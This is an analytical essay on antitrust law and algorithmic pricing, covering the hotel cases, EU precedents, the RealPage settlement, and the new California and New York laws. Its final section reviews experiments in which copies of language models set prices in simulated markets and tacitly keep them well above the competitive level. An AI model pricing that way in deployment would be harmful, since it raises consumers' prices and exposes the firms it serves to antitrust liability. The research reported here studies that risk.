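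### Atlantic City: an agreement inferred from conduct

The Atlantic City complaint also failed at first. In September 2024 a New Jersey trial judge, following the Nevada trial court's reasoning, dismissed it because it did not adequately allege an agreement among the hotels. She noted that the hotels had adopted the software at different times over fourteen years and kept the final say over their prices. She also found no allegation that Cendyn had pooled their data. Law360's *Cornish-Adebiyi et al v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc. et al* reported that, after the Las Vegas ruling, the casinos told the Third Circuit that the claims in the two cases were "nearly identical".

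The court reversed the dismissal anyway. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss.

Judge Theodore McKee found parallel conduct in the hotels' continuing use of the software combined with the changes in their prices and occupancy. According to the guests' figures, the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8% between 2017 and 2019 while their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 they rented out 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. He gave little weight to the hotels' different adoption dates because the guests did not claim that the conspiracy began when the hotels signed up. He added that a learning system might make collusion possible only after more competitors were feeding it data.

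General inflation accounts for part of the 25%, since American consumer prices rose by about 14% between 2019 and 2022. The Hard Rock, a defendant that opened in 2018, does not fit the pattern, because its prices showed no clear trend and its occupancy mostly rose.

The guests argued that years of losses after the 2008 recession, in a market with few competitors and high barriers to entry, gave the hotels a motive to conspire. McKee acknowledged that in such a market, a motive and a failure to undercut rivals may reflect only lawful tacit collusion.

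He thought casino hotels were different because a cheap room brings in a gambler. State reports cited in the opinion put gambling at 72% of the industry's revenue in 2017 and 55% in 2019, with rooms contributing less than a fifth in both years. A casino hotel with empty rooms should therefore have been especially keen to cut its rates. Keeping rates high made sense only if the hotel knew its rivals would do the same, and the court could "think of no other explanation".

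There is at least one other explanation. The software may have shown each hotel separately that it had been renting out too many rooms at too low a price, perhaps to guests who gambled little. The Ninth Circuit took roughly that view of a similar allegation about Las Vegas, observing that it is not anticompetitive for a firm to shift its focus from revenue to profit. This explanation did not help the casinos at this stage because the guests needed only a plausible account, not the most probable one. The casinos can bring evidence for it later in the case.

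The alleged exchange of data was the main support for the rim, meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves. The guests alleged that each hotel knew its recommendations drew on confidential data from all of them, and knew that the others knew this too, so each could follow the recommendations expecting that its rivals would not undercut it. The guests also quoted a former Cendyn executive, who had advised hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom", and alleged that Cendyn had led discussions on avoiding price wars that included staff from the defendant hotels. The trial judge had wanted more detail about how the algorithm passed on information. McKee thought this unreasonable because the guests could not explain proprietary software before discovery.

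The casinos' right to override the software was not a defense. McKee wrote that competitors fix prices when they agree on them, even if they don't always keep to the agreement. A 90% acceptance rate supported the inference that the casinos had agreed, though he conceded that the inference might have failed if they had routinely departed from the software's recommendations.

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group on the casinos' side, asked whether petrol stations that put the same pricing formula in their Excel spreadsheets would be breaking the law. McKee said the guests had alleged much more than a shared formula. A spreadsheet does not collect confidential data from every competitor and return a price based on it, and its users have no assurance about what the others will charge. Borrowing a comparison from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal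 Trade Commission, he said that if a man named Bob may not gather everyone's confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not do so either.

The case now continues in the trial court, where the guests will need evidence to support their allegations. *Casinos Lose Bid For 3rd Circ. Redo In Room-Pricing Suit* (Santoni, 2026) reported on 5 October that the Third Circuit had denied the casinos' request to reconsider its ruling. *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the Supreme Court may review the ruling.

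### How far the courts disagree

The two appeals courts disagree less than their opposite results suggest. The Third Circuit revived a hub-and-spoke claim, which the Las Vegas guests had given up. It rejected reasoning from the Nevada trial court, but the Ninth Circuit had never reviewed that part of the Nevada decision. The Third Circuit also did not rule on whether separate licences could be unlawful without a rim, meaning an agreement among the hotels. Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas*, a longer copy of the Arnold & Porter advisory, attributes the different outcomes to the facts alleged and not to conflicting legal standards.

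That seems right about the law. Bea wrote that competing hotels would "undoubtedly" violate Section 1 if they agreed to abide by a third party's recommendations, and his footnote on shared data describes the allegation that McKee later relied on. But the judges drew different conclusions from similar facts. Bea thought hotels might accept most recommendations because they trusted the software or found it convenient, while McKee took a high acceptance rate as a sign of agreement. A plaintiff in the Ninth Circuit who alleged pooled data and an agreement among the hotels would have a much stronger case than Gibson did, though the court would perhaps be less sympathetic than the one in the Atlantic City case.

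The two complaints also describe the same products during some of the same years. If discovery in New Jersey shows that Cendyn never used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, the guests there will lose their main support for alleging an agreement among the hotels, and their case will be much more like the one that failed.

Other courts seem to give confidential data similar importance. PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing*, which summarises a survey by the law firm Paul Weiss, reports that judges have generally been more receptive to claims about pooled confidential data than to claims about public data or a company's own data. A related appeal is before the Seventh Circuit in Chicago. Perlman's *Hotels, Amadeus Defend Info Exchange Win At 7th Circ* (2026) reports that luxury hotel chains and a different supplier, Amadeus, are defending the dismissal of a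 suit over an exchange of sensitive information. They say they merely used a lawful benchmarking service.

### The European rule on platforms and facilitators

European law makes it easier to prove that users of a common system colluded. The leading case is *Eturas* (2016), which the Court of Justice decided on a reference from a Lithuanian court. Eturas ran an online booking system that many Lithuanian travel agencies used. In August 2009 it sent the agencies a message through the system, saying it would cap their online discounts at 3%. It then changed the software to apply the cap. An agency could still give a larger discount, but only by taking extra technical steps, much as a hotel employee needs permission to override GuestREV.

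The Lithuanian competition authority found that Eturas and thirty agencies had taken part in an anticompetitive practice. Several agencies replied that they had never agreed to the cap, or had not read the message. The Court of Justice held that if the authority proved an agency knew of the message, the agency could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice with the others. The agency could rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that it had publicly distanced itself from the cap, reported it to the authorities or systematically given larger discounts. The sending of the message was not enough to prove that an agency knew of it, but a court could consider it along with other evidence.

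So an agency could be liable for staying silent and carrying on as before. An American plaintiff could use the same facts, which resemble the letters in *Interstate Circuit*, but would still have to persuade the court to infer an agreement, whereas in Europe an agency that knew of the cap would have to explain its conduct.

*AC-Treuhand* (2015) concerned the hub. AC-Treuhand was a Swiss consultancy that organised meetings for a cartel in heat stabilisers, which are additives for plastics. It also collected and supplied sales data and offered to mediate when the producers disagreed. The European Commission fined it €348,000. The consultancy argued that it could not have restricted competition in heat stabilisers because it did not make or sell them. One of the court's advisers, Advocate General Nils Wahl, agreed.

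The Court of Justice upheld the fine. A firm can infringe Article 101 without being active in the cartel's market if it intended to contribute to the participants' common aims and either knew what they were doing or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. In the Las Vegas case, Cendyn's licences did not violate Section 1 partly because Cendyn was not active in the market for rooms. Being outside that market would not exempt a software supplier from Article 101. But the producers who hired AC-Treuhand were already colluding and hired it to help them do so. The judgment does not make a supplier liable for selling the same product to customers who act independently.

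### Separate owners, one model, no pooled data

The second version of the example is closer to the Las Vegas case as the guests argued it on appeal. Twenty owners in one market have each taken out a licence without agreeing on anything with each other. If prices rise, a customer can show that the owners used the same supplier and that prices then went up, which the Ninth Circuit found insufficient.

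Cendyn's software gives advice, whereas the model in the example makes the decisions, and this difference might help the customer. If the licence obliged an owner to accept the model's prices, it would raise the question about binding delegation that Bea left open, and the customer could argue that the licence restrains the owner's freedom to compete. Even then, a court that examined each licence separately would find that it covered 5% of the market. The court would see the effect on competition only if it considered all twenty licences together, which the Ninth Circuit would not do.

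The Third Circuit's approach helps the customer a little more. A market of twenty equal firms is not concentrated enough for rivals to keep prices high easily by watching one another. Each firm has 5% of sales and could gain a great deal by undercutting the other nineteen, so it is more suspicious if none does than it would be in a market of four or five firms. The defendants would answer that twenty copies of one program can be expected to choose similar prices when given similar facts. The customer would also still lack a rim, meaning an agreement among the owners themselves, because they have exchanged no data and none has any assurance about what the others will do. McKee distinguished the Atlantic City allegations from software that firms use "separately and independently", which fairly describes these isolated copies.

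A few additional facts would change the position considerably:

| What the customer can also prove | United States | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing more | No agreement | No contact, so no concerted practice |
| Each owner knows that its rivals use the model | Probably still no agreement | Probably still no concerted practice |
| The supplier told all the owners that the model would avoid price wars, and they carried on using it | Evidence of a rim, especially if each owner relied on the others to do the same | A good case for presuming that owners who knew took part |
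| The copies set prices using rivals' confidential data, and the owners know it | A plausible claim in the Third Circuit and possibly in the Ninth | A strong case for an unlawful exchange of information |

The supplier therefore has considerable influence over its customers' legal risk. Advertising the model as a way to raise profits gives a plaintiff very little evidence, but if the supplier tells all twenty owners that their competitors' copies will not undercut them, it has sent something close to the message in *Eturas*. A supplier with competent lawyers would avoid saying this, and the copies might still keep prices high.

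It may also be hard to say whether the companies' data are separate. Even if the copies never communicate, the supplier could train the next version of the model on records from all its clients. The weights of each company's copy would then reflect what the model learned from rivals' confidential records. PYMNTS notes that courts and regulators may treat training on competitors' data differently from using the data to generate a particular price, a distinction that appears in the Justice Department's settlements over RealPage, a supplier of rent-setting software.

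All of this concerns the twenty companies that share a market. The other twenty have no common price to fix, so their customers would have no price-fixing claim like the one the Atlantic City guests have made, even if the companies pooled their data and messaged each other openly.

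## The RealPage settlement and the state laws on shared pricing algorithms

In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The government alleged that landlords gave RealPage confidential records and that its software used one landlord's records to help price another's apartments. The isolated copies in the second version of the forty-company example do not use one company's records to help set another's prices. The resulting settlement restricts the sharing of landlords' data in great detail, but does not limit how many competing landlords may use the same model to set rents. California and New York passed their own laws on shared pricing algorithms in October 2025, and their reach depends largely on how they define the data involved.

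### What the Justice Department alleged

RealPage is the largest American supplier of rent-setting software for ordinary apartment buildings. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement, AI Revenue Management (AIRM) and an older RealPage product, YieldStar, drew on competing landlords' rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. Both took these records from the systems landlords use to collect rent and keep accounts. A third product, Lease Rent Options, used information that landlords typed in, which had sometimes included confidential information.

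The complaint accused RealPage and the landlords of breaking Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to share sensitive information. It also alleged that they had agreed to align their pricing simply by agreeing to use the software as RealPage had designed it. It accused RealPage of breaking Section 2 by monopolising the market for such software, alleging that no rival could match its recommendations without a similar store of confidential data. In January 2025 the government added six property managers as defendants.

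The alignment claim comes closest to treating a shared model as unlawful in itself. The Department relied on each landlord's separate agreement with RealPage and argued that these agreements "collectively" harmed competition. In the Las Vegas hotel case, the Ninth Circuit refused to add up licences in that way. As evidence that the parties knew what the software would do, the Department cited their use of the saying that a rising tide raises all ships. It also cited the design of the software, which calculated a price range from competitors' rents and could recommend a rent above that range but not below it. Competing landlords also allegedly discussed pricing strategies at meetings hosted by RealPage.

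Crowell's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision* interprets the Justice Department's position as requiring no evidence of a backroom deal or direct contact between competitors. That is a fair reading, but the Department never separated the shared model from the shared data. Its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on the landlord Willow Bridge attributes the harm to "a common pricing model" that runs on competitors' confidential information, so it is unclear whether the Department would have sued over the model alone.

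### What RealPage may do with landlords' data

The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), filed on 24 November 2025, distinguishes between running the software and training the models inside it. RealPage may not use other owners' nonpublic data during "runtime operation", when the software produces a rent for a particular building. Nonpublic data includes the rents tenants actually pay, discounts, occupancy, lease expiry dates and the landlord's settings in the software. Advertised rents count as public, so the software can still use them.

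There are two exceptions. If a building has less than two years of records and its owner has nothing comparable, RealPage may use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. RealPage may also keep using surveys of competing landlords that it collected up to 30 September 2024.

The training rules are looser. RealPage may train on other owners' nonpublic data if the data are at least twelve months old and do not come from an active lease. For example, RealPage could use a one-year lease that begins on 1 March 2026 from March 2027, when the record is a year old and the lease has ended. It could use a two-year lease with the same start date from July 2027, while the tenant still lives there, because leases in a database copy at least 16 months old no longer count as active. The Department accepted this because only about 7% of American leases run for longer than a year.

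Only one of AIRM's three models may use rents themselves as an input, the one that predicts whether a tenant will renew at a given rent. The other two predict applications for an apartment and renewals before the landlord has approved an offer.

The Justice Department says it was guided by the principle that firms should not base prices on insight from their competitors' confidential data. The training rules compromise on that principle. A year-old rent reveals little about what a rival charges today, but the renewal model learns from many landlords' records how willing tenants are to accept an increase, and that willingness probably changes more slowly.

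The judgment also bars new models trained on rivals' confidential data from identifying geographic effects narrower than the whole country, but it allows the three existing models to identify effects down to the state level. The Department thought this exception safe because states tend to be larger than the metropolitan areas in which landlords compete. But Rhode Island lies entirely inside the Providence metropolitan area, and the District of Columbia, which the judgment includes in its definition of "States", is only part of metropolitan Washington.

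### Symmetrical limits and a monitor

Several terms change how the software behaves once it has the data. One requires RealPage to let landlords extend recommendations by the same percentage below the market range as above it. If the software puts the market range for a two-bedroom apartment at $1,500 to $2,000 and recommendations can rise to $2,100 (5% above the top), RealPage must let the landlord allow them to fall to $1,425 (5% below the bottom). The limits on how far a recommendation can move from one day to the next must also be symmetrical, and the landlord chooses the percentage.

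RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting its recommendations or make them harder to reject. It can still offer a feature that accepts recommendations automatically, provided each landlord sets its own limits. It also may not lower the number of apartments a building aims to let, which would push up the recommended rent. When a type of apartment has reached its target occupancy, any further increase in the recommended rent must be based on the building's own information.

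These terms protect a landlord's freedom to decide, but they do not require the landlord to use it. Twenty landlords could each set wide limits, turn on automatic acceptance and never review a rent. In the Atlantic City case, the Third Circuit thought a right to override the software was no defence if competitors had agreed to follow its recommendations. Without such an agreement, the right to override protects tenants only if landlords use it.

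A court-appointed monitor, whom RealPage pays, will check compliance. The monitor can interview staff, inspect the code and obtain documents that show how RealPage trains its models, and must report to the Department every year. The monitor thus has much better access than the hotel guests had when they drafted their complaints. But the monitor serves for only three years, which the Department can extend by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts for seven years unless the Department ends it after four. The monitor's reports are generally confidential, so tenants may never learn what they contain. The Department can also inspect the code for as long as the judgment lasts, and for five years it can ask the court for further measures if it decides that the existing ones have failed.

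RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, and the judgment does not require it to compensate tenants.

### The critics and the court's approval

The Tunney Act of 1974 requires the Department to invite public comments on an antitrust settlement before a court can approve it. The American Antitrust Institute (2026) submitted a critical commentary, *Closing Costs*. Its summary, *AAI Files Comments with DOJ on Proposed RealPage Settlement*, questions whether the terms would prevent RealPage from continuing as an "algorithmic cartel manager" and urges the Department to answer so that renters can judge the deal.

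In its *Response to Public Comments* (2026), the Justice Department counted eight comments and stood by the settlement. It had told the court that the deal fully resolved the problem, according to Perlman's *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (2026). In explaining the settlement, the Department also gave a practical reason for it, which was to avoid the delay, expense and uncertainty of a full trial. The Department had reason to be uncertain, because three months before it settled, the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas hotel case. That ruling did not bind the North Carolina court hearing the RealPage case, but RealPage would certainly have cited it against the alignment claim.

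The court approved the settlement in May 2026. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported the approval on 19 May, and a later settlement that the Justice Department (2026) filed in July refers to the RealPage judgment as already entered. The approval is little evidence that the remedy will work, because under the case law the Department cited, a judge in a Tunney Act review confirms only that a settlement is "within the reaches of the public interest", not that it is the best remedy.

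Litigation continued after the approval. A group of states asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal had made their claims moot (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). Tenants have recovered money through a separate private case in Tennessee against RealPage and dozens of landlords. *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* (Monterose, 2026) reported in October that the judge had given final approval to settlements worth about $360 million. A legal expert quoted in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) thought this was not necessarily the final word on algorithmic pricing.

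### What the landlords' judgments add

The Department also settled with several of the landlords, and the written terms are stricter than RealPage's. The first was Cortland, which had to move from RealPage's software to its own within 30 days. Its software may not use other companies' nonpublic data even for training, according to the Justice Department (2025).

Greystar is much larger, with over 820,000 rental units according to Courthouse News. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Judgment* (2026), entered on 2 March, bars Greystar from using rent-setting software trained on any nonpublic data, however old, except that of the building's own owner. Greystar also may not agree with another owner or manager, "expressly or tacitly", to use a particular product. This term targets agreement among competitors, the kind of agreement the Las Vegas guests had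 stopped alleging.

But the same judgment lets Greystar use any product that meets the RealPage terms, despite the stricter rules, so Greystar can go back to a RealPage model trained on rivals' year-old records. The states' settlement with the landlord LivCor, set out in the Colorado Attorney General's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal With Prejudice* (2026), has a similar exception. It also lets LivCor train its own models on records pooled from different owners, as long as the records leave out rents, discounts and occupancy. LivCor paid the states $7 million. MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reported the court's approval on 26 June.

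Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 units, was the fifth defendant to settle, according to Mondaq's *DOJ’s Proposed Settlement With Property Manager Targets Algorithmic Pricing Coordination*. The terms proposed in July 2026 would bar its own software from pooling confidential data from different owners whose buildings it manages. The Justice Department would let Willow Bridge license that software to others, hoping to increase competition among suppliers. More suppliers would help tenants if landlords chose different ones, but the products might differ only superficially if every supplier built on the same general-purpose AI model.

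### Sharing a model without sharing data

One term of the RealPage judgment restricts a shared input that contains no confidential data. When a building has too little history, RealPage can use a "synthetic curve", an artificial estimate of supply or demand made without lease records or nonpublic information. RealPage may not use the same synthetic curve for different owners in one metropolitan area. The Justice Department explains that competing properties could otherwise align their prices by relying on it.

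That reasoning applies with some force to a shared model. If two landlords who estimate demand from the same synthetic curve may drift towards the same rent, twenty landlords who rely on the same model weights may do so too. Yet the judgment lets RealPage give the same trained models to every landlord in a city. The Department could answer that a trained model still responds to each building's own records, whereas a synthetic curve replaces them. But this difference shrinks when buildings are alike and the model has learned one general way of reacting to competitors.

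In the second version of the example, the supplier could comply with nearly all the data terms without changing anything, because each copy of the model uses only its owner's records and whatever rivals advertise. If the twenty companies in the market were landlords, they could all keep using the same model. A consent judgment binds only the parties and those who act with them, so it would not cover a general-purpose model from an unrelated supplier. Greystar's judgment excludes "general purpose spreadsheet software like Microsoft Excel" from its rules. A language model that recommends rents is harder to exclude, because the rules cover any software or service that generates rental prices, but it would break them only if it used data they prohibit.

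Restrictions on data therefore work best if data cause the high prices. In experiments, models have learned to charge high prices without exchanging any data, which casts doubt on that assumption.

### California's law on common pricing algorithms

California's AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to every industry. It amends the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust statute. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any methodology that two or more persons use and that "uses competitor data" to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price or commercial term. The word "methodology" probably covers separate copies of one model, since the copies' owners need not share a computer or an account.

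The law does not define competitor data or limit the phrase to confidential data, so it is wider than the RealPage terms. A copy of a model seems to use competitor data if it reads rivals' advertised prices before setting its owner's price, but not if it looks only at its owner's costs, sales and stock. A model that has never received competitors' data falls outside the definition, however many competitors use it. Training is a harder case because a general-purpose model may have read millions of old price lists on the internet, and a court would have to decide whether the model still "uses" them when it sets a price.

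Meeting the definition does not make an algorithm illegal. California prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, which adds little to existing law. It also prohibits using or distributing one while coercing another person to adopt the recommended price. This second ban could apply to a supplier whose licence requires each owner to accept the model's prices. The Ninth Circuit did not rule on that kind of binding delegation in the Las Vegas case. The coercion ban would not apply where an owner willingly leaves all pricing to the model.

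AB 325 also makes it easier to bring a case. A complaint under the Cartwright Act must plausibly allege an agreement, but it need not allege facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. This would help a plaintiff with evidence like that in the Atlantic City complaint, but a customer of the twenty isolated companies would still have to allege an agreement.

Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. A companion law, SB 763, raised the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million and added civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

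### New York's ban on algorithmic rent-setting

New York's law took effect on 15 December 2025 and covers only residential rents. It would apply to the forty companies only if they were landlords, but for landlords it goes further than California's law. It forbids owners and managers from setting rents or other lease terms on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function", if they do so knowingly or with reckless disregard. The tenant does not have to prove that the landlords agreed with each other.

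Software performs a coordinating function if it does three things:

1. It collects past or current rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more owners or managers.
2. It analyses that information by computer, which includes training an algorithm on it.
3. It recommends rents, occupancy levels or other lease terms to a landlord.

Twenty landlords who each run a copy of the software on their own computers, using only their own records, do not meet the first condition. The answer is less clear if the supplier hosts all the copies. The supplier then collects records from twenty owners, analyses them and returns twenty sets of recommendations, which literally meets every condition even if it never combines the records. A court would probably require some combining of records, since it is hard to see what the software would otherwise be coordinating, but the definition does not plainly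 require it.

New York's law is clearer about training. It covers historical rents and has no exemption for data more than a year old, so software that complies with the RealPage settlement may still be illegal in the state. The ban is part of the Donnelly Act, New York's antitrust statute, which provides for treble damages and for fines of up to $1 million for companies.

The table shows how the three sets of rules would apply to the twenty companies that share a market, if they were landlords and the RealPage terms bound their supplier.

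| What the copies or the supplier do | RealPage terms | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each copy uses only its owner's records | Allowed | Outside the definition | Probably outside the definition |
| Each copy also reads rivals' advertised rents | Allowed | Inside the definition, but lawful without an agreement or coercion | Arguable, because the software may not be collecting them "from" the owners |
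| The supplier trains the model on all its clients' old leases | Allowed within limits | Probably inside the definition, but lawful without an agreement or coercion | Prohibited if the landlords know or are reckless |
| The licence obliges owners to accept the model's rents | Prohibited | Probably unlawful coercion if the model uses competitor data | No difference, because the ban depends on the data |

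Other states are following. New Jersey passed two laws in 2026 on algorithmic rent-setting and on surveillance pricing, as Crowell reports.

### RealPage's free-speech challenge

RealPage sued in federal court in November 2025 to stop New York from enforcing its ban. It argued that the First Amendment protects its recommendations as speech, and that the state was suppressing advice even when it was based on public information. *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) provides some support for this argument. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the use of pharmacy records for marketing drugs and treated creating and disseminating information as speech.

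New York can cite *Giboney v. Empire Storage* (1949), in which the Court held that the First Amendment does not protect speech that is integral to an unlawful restraint of trade. Competitors generally use words to fix prices, and the Sherman Act can still constitutionally prohibit it. A rent recommendation is also less like advice when the software puts it into effect without anyone reading it.

But *Giboney* concerned speech that furthered conduct that was already illegal. California's law is fairly safe on this point, because it requires an agreement in restraint of trade or coercion. New York's ban does not require proof that the landlords agreed. This makes it more useful against owners who have never heard of each other, but it also makes it harder for the state to argue that the software's advice was part of some other offence.

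## Experiments with copies of one model as competitors

Limits on shared data, like those in the RealPage settlement, will not keep prices down if competitors' use of the same model is enough to raise them. Researchers have tested this possibility in simulated markets where AI agents set prices for competing firms and cannot communicate. In most of these experiments, each agent is a language model that receives the market's recent history and outputs a price.

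Two papers established the method. Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices and gradually shifts towards those that earn well. Pairs of these programs settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to cooperate. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, instructed GPT-4 agents in the same market to maximise long-run profit, and the agents also kept prices high. In both papers the competing firms ran the same algorithm, as do the twenty companies that share a market in the second version of the forty-company example.

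### Four firms and four models

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) enlarged this market to four firms and varied which model each firm ran. The models were the cheapest Gemini model sold by Google, the cheapest Claude model from Anthropic, the cheapest GPT model from OpenAI and the cheapest DeepSeek model from DeepSeek. Lee tested eleven markets: four in which every firm ran the same model (one for each model), six in which two firms ran one model and two ran another (one for each pair of models), and one in which each firm ran a different model. Each market had 20 runs of 200 periods.

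The agents' instructions were to maximise the firm's profit over the long run, and did not mention coordination or undercutting. In each period an agent saw everyone's prices for the last 20 periods, its own sales and profits, and two short notes it had written the period before. It never saw the formula that turned prices into sales:

q_i = exp((2 − p_i)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p_1)/0.25) + … + exp((2 − p_4)/0.25) + 1]

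Here p_i is the firm's price and q_i is its share of all potential customers. The 2 stands for product quality and the 0.25 for how different the four products seem to customers. The final 1 represents the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make, so a firm's profit is (p_i − 1) × q_i.

The competitive price in this market is 1.33, at which no firm can gain by changing its own price alone. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, and each firm then earns 0.0815. A monopolist that owned all four firms would charge 2.05, and each firm would earn 0.2011. The collusion index measures how far the firms have moved from the first profit towards the second. If they earn 0.17 each, it is

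(0.17 − 0.0815) / (0.2011 − 0.0815) = 0.74,

which means that they have captured 74% of the extra profit available to a monopolist.

Each firm has a strong incentive to undercut the monopoly price. If three firms charge 2.05 and the fourth cuts its price to 1.50, the fourth firm's share of customers rises from 19% to 68% and its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34. The profit of each of the other three falls to 0.08, slightly less than it would earn under competition.

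The table gives Lee's averages for the last 50 periods. A run counts as settled if prices changed in no more than five of those periods.

| Firms in the market | Collusion index | Average price | Settled runs out of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
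| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Four copies of Claude that could see one another's prices but had no other contact charged 43% more than the competitive price. Four copies of DeepSeek charged much closer to the competitive price, and half of their runs ended near it. Whether copies of one model charge high prices therefore depends heavily on the model.

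The result for GPT shows a weakness of the index. Its negative score looks like fierce competition, but the average price was well above what a monopolist would charge. In 14 of the 20 runs prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying, which hurt the firms as well. Something similar happened in some of the Gemini runs, where the price stayed at 3.00, the figure all four firms had posted in the first period. At that price the demand formula gives an index of −0.40, because 93% of customers buy nothing. (Lee writes that four Gemini runs froze there, but also counts 18 of the 20 as earning substantially more than the competitive profit, so the true number was probably two.)

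Every Gemini firm in every run opened at 3.00, and every Claude firm opened at 2.50. Agreeing on a price is usually a large part of the difficulty of colluding without talking, because many prices are above the competitive one and human managers would have to guess which their rivals had in mind. Copies of one model can start from the same price simply because they are copies.

### What happened when the models differed

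If identical openings were the main cause of high prices, mixing models should have lowered them. Lee expected this but found no clear effect. The mixed markets averaged 0.31 on the index and the single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most collusive market combined Gemini with Claude.

Lee's explanation is that Gemini starts high and stops adjusting after about 30 periods, so a market with two Gemini firms tends to settle at a high price. Claude starts lower, and when paired with DeepSeek it followed DeepSeek's early price cuts before it stopped adjusting. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Lee found no reliable effect for any single mixture on the main statistical test, though the market with one firm on each model narrowly passed a secondary test. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to a rule that competitors must use different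 models, and such a rule might do harm if the second model were Gemini.

Where Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, the Gemini firms kept the price up but the DeepSeek firms gained more. The DeepSeek firms charged 1.79 on average and the Gemini firms 1.85, and this six-cent difference shifted a good part of the extra profit to DeepSeek. A competition authority that pursued the firm with the largest gain would therefore be pursuing a follower, not the price leader.

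The experiment is limited because Lee used the cheapest models, turned their reasoning off or down to the minimum, and tested only one wording of the instructions in one artificial market. The ranking of the four models will probably be out of date within months.

### Patience, data and the number of firms

Real competitors differ in more than their choice of model. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested these other differences one at a time, mostly with DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model that reasons in writing before it answers. Two identical agents told to consider long-run profit priced 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when one of the two was told to consider only short-run profit, and to 7% when one had less information about its rival's past prices. It fell to between 2% and 8% when a language model was paired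 with a Q-learning program. Pairing a larger and a smaller version of the model left the figure almost unchanged, at 21%, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed.

Prices rose when a third firm was added, to 36% above the competitive level, then fell to 11% above it with four firms and 3% with five.

Standard theory explains why both patience and numbers matter. Suppose firms charge the monopoly price until one of them cheats, and charge the competitive price for ever afterwards. Let δ be the weight a firm gives to next period's profit compared with this period's. Cheating does not pay if

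δ ≥ (profit from cheating − monopoly profit) / (profit from cheating − competitive profit).

With Lee's four firms and a price cut to 1.50, the threshold for δ is (0.342 − 0.201) / (0.342 − 0.0815) = 0.54. With twenty firms, the same demand formula gives a higher monopoly price, about 2.37, but a monopoly profit of only 0.056 per firm. A firm that undercuts to 1.50 would earn 0.29, five times as much. With a competitive profit of 0.013, the threshold rises to 0.85.

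A firm that changes its prices every day can easily be that patient, since it values tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's. In theory, then, the twenty companies could keep prices high, but the theory does not predict that they will. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that they would not. Lee's results are less reassuring, because four Claude firms priced 43% above the competitive level. Four DeepSeek firms in the same experiment priced 13% above it, close to the 11% that Keppo and colleagues found with a different DeepSeek model. The number of firms at which high prices collapse may well depend on the model.

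Pricing may also depend on how each owner sets up its copy. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a harsher market, in which customers see no difference between the products and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Ordinary learning algorithms usually drive prices in such a market down to about cost. Language models that chose a price every period after reading the raw history of prices, including their rival's, kept prices well above cost. Those that read summaries of their own profits, and only occasionally chose a range of prices to draw from, moved towards the competitive price when they faced one another.

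This gives some support to California's decision to cover any pricing algorithm that "uses competitor data", including public data, but the support is limited because Bichler and colleagues compared set-ups that differed in several ways at once. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It found that agents that keep meeting the same rival charge more than agents that face a changing set of rivals. It reports the same pattern for some language models even when their instructions left out the rival's price.

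### Punishment or poor learning

Economists disagree about whether to call these high prices collusion. In the usual theory, a cartel survives because its members expect punishment if they cheat. In Lee's market, a firm that cuts its price to 1.50 gains 0.14 in the first period. If the other three then match the cut, all four earn 0.12 a period instead of 0.20, and after two such periods the first firm has lost more than it gained. But high prices can also persist without any threat of punishment, if the agents have failed to discover that a lower price would earn more.

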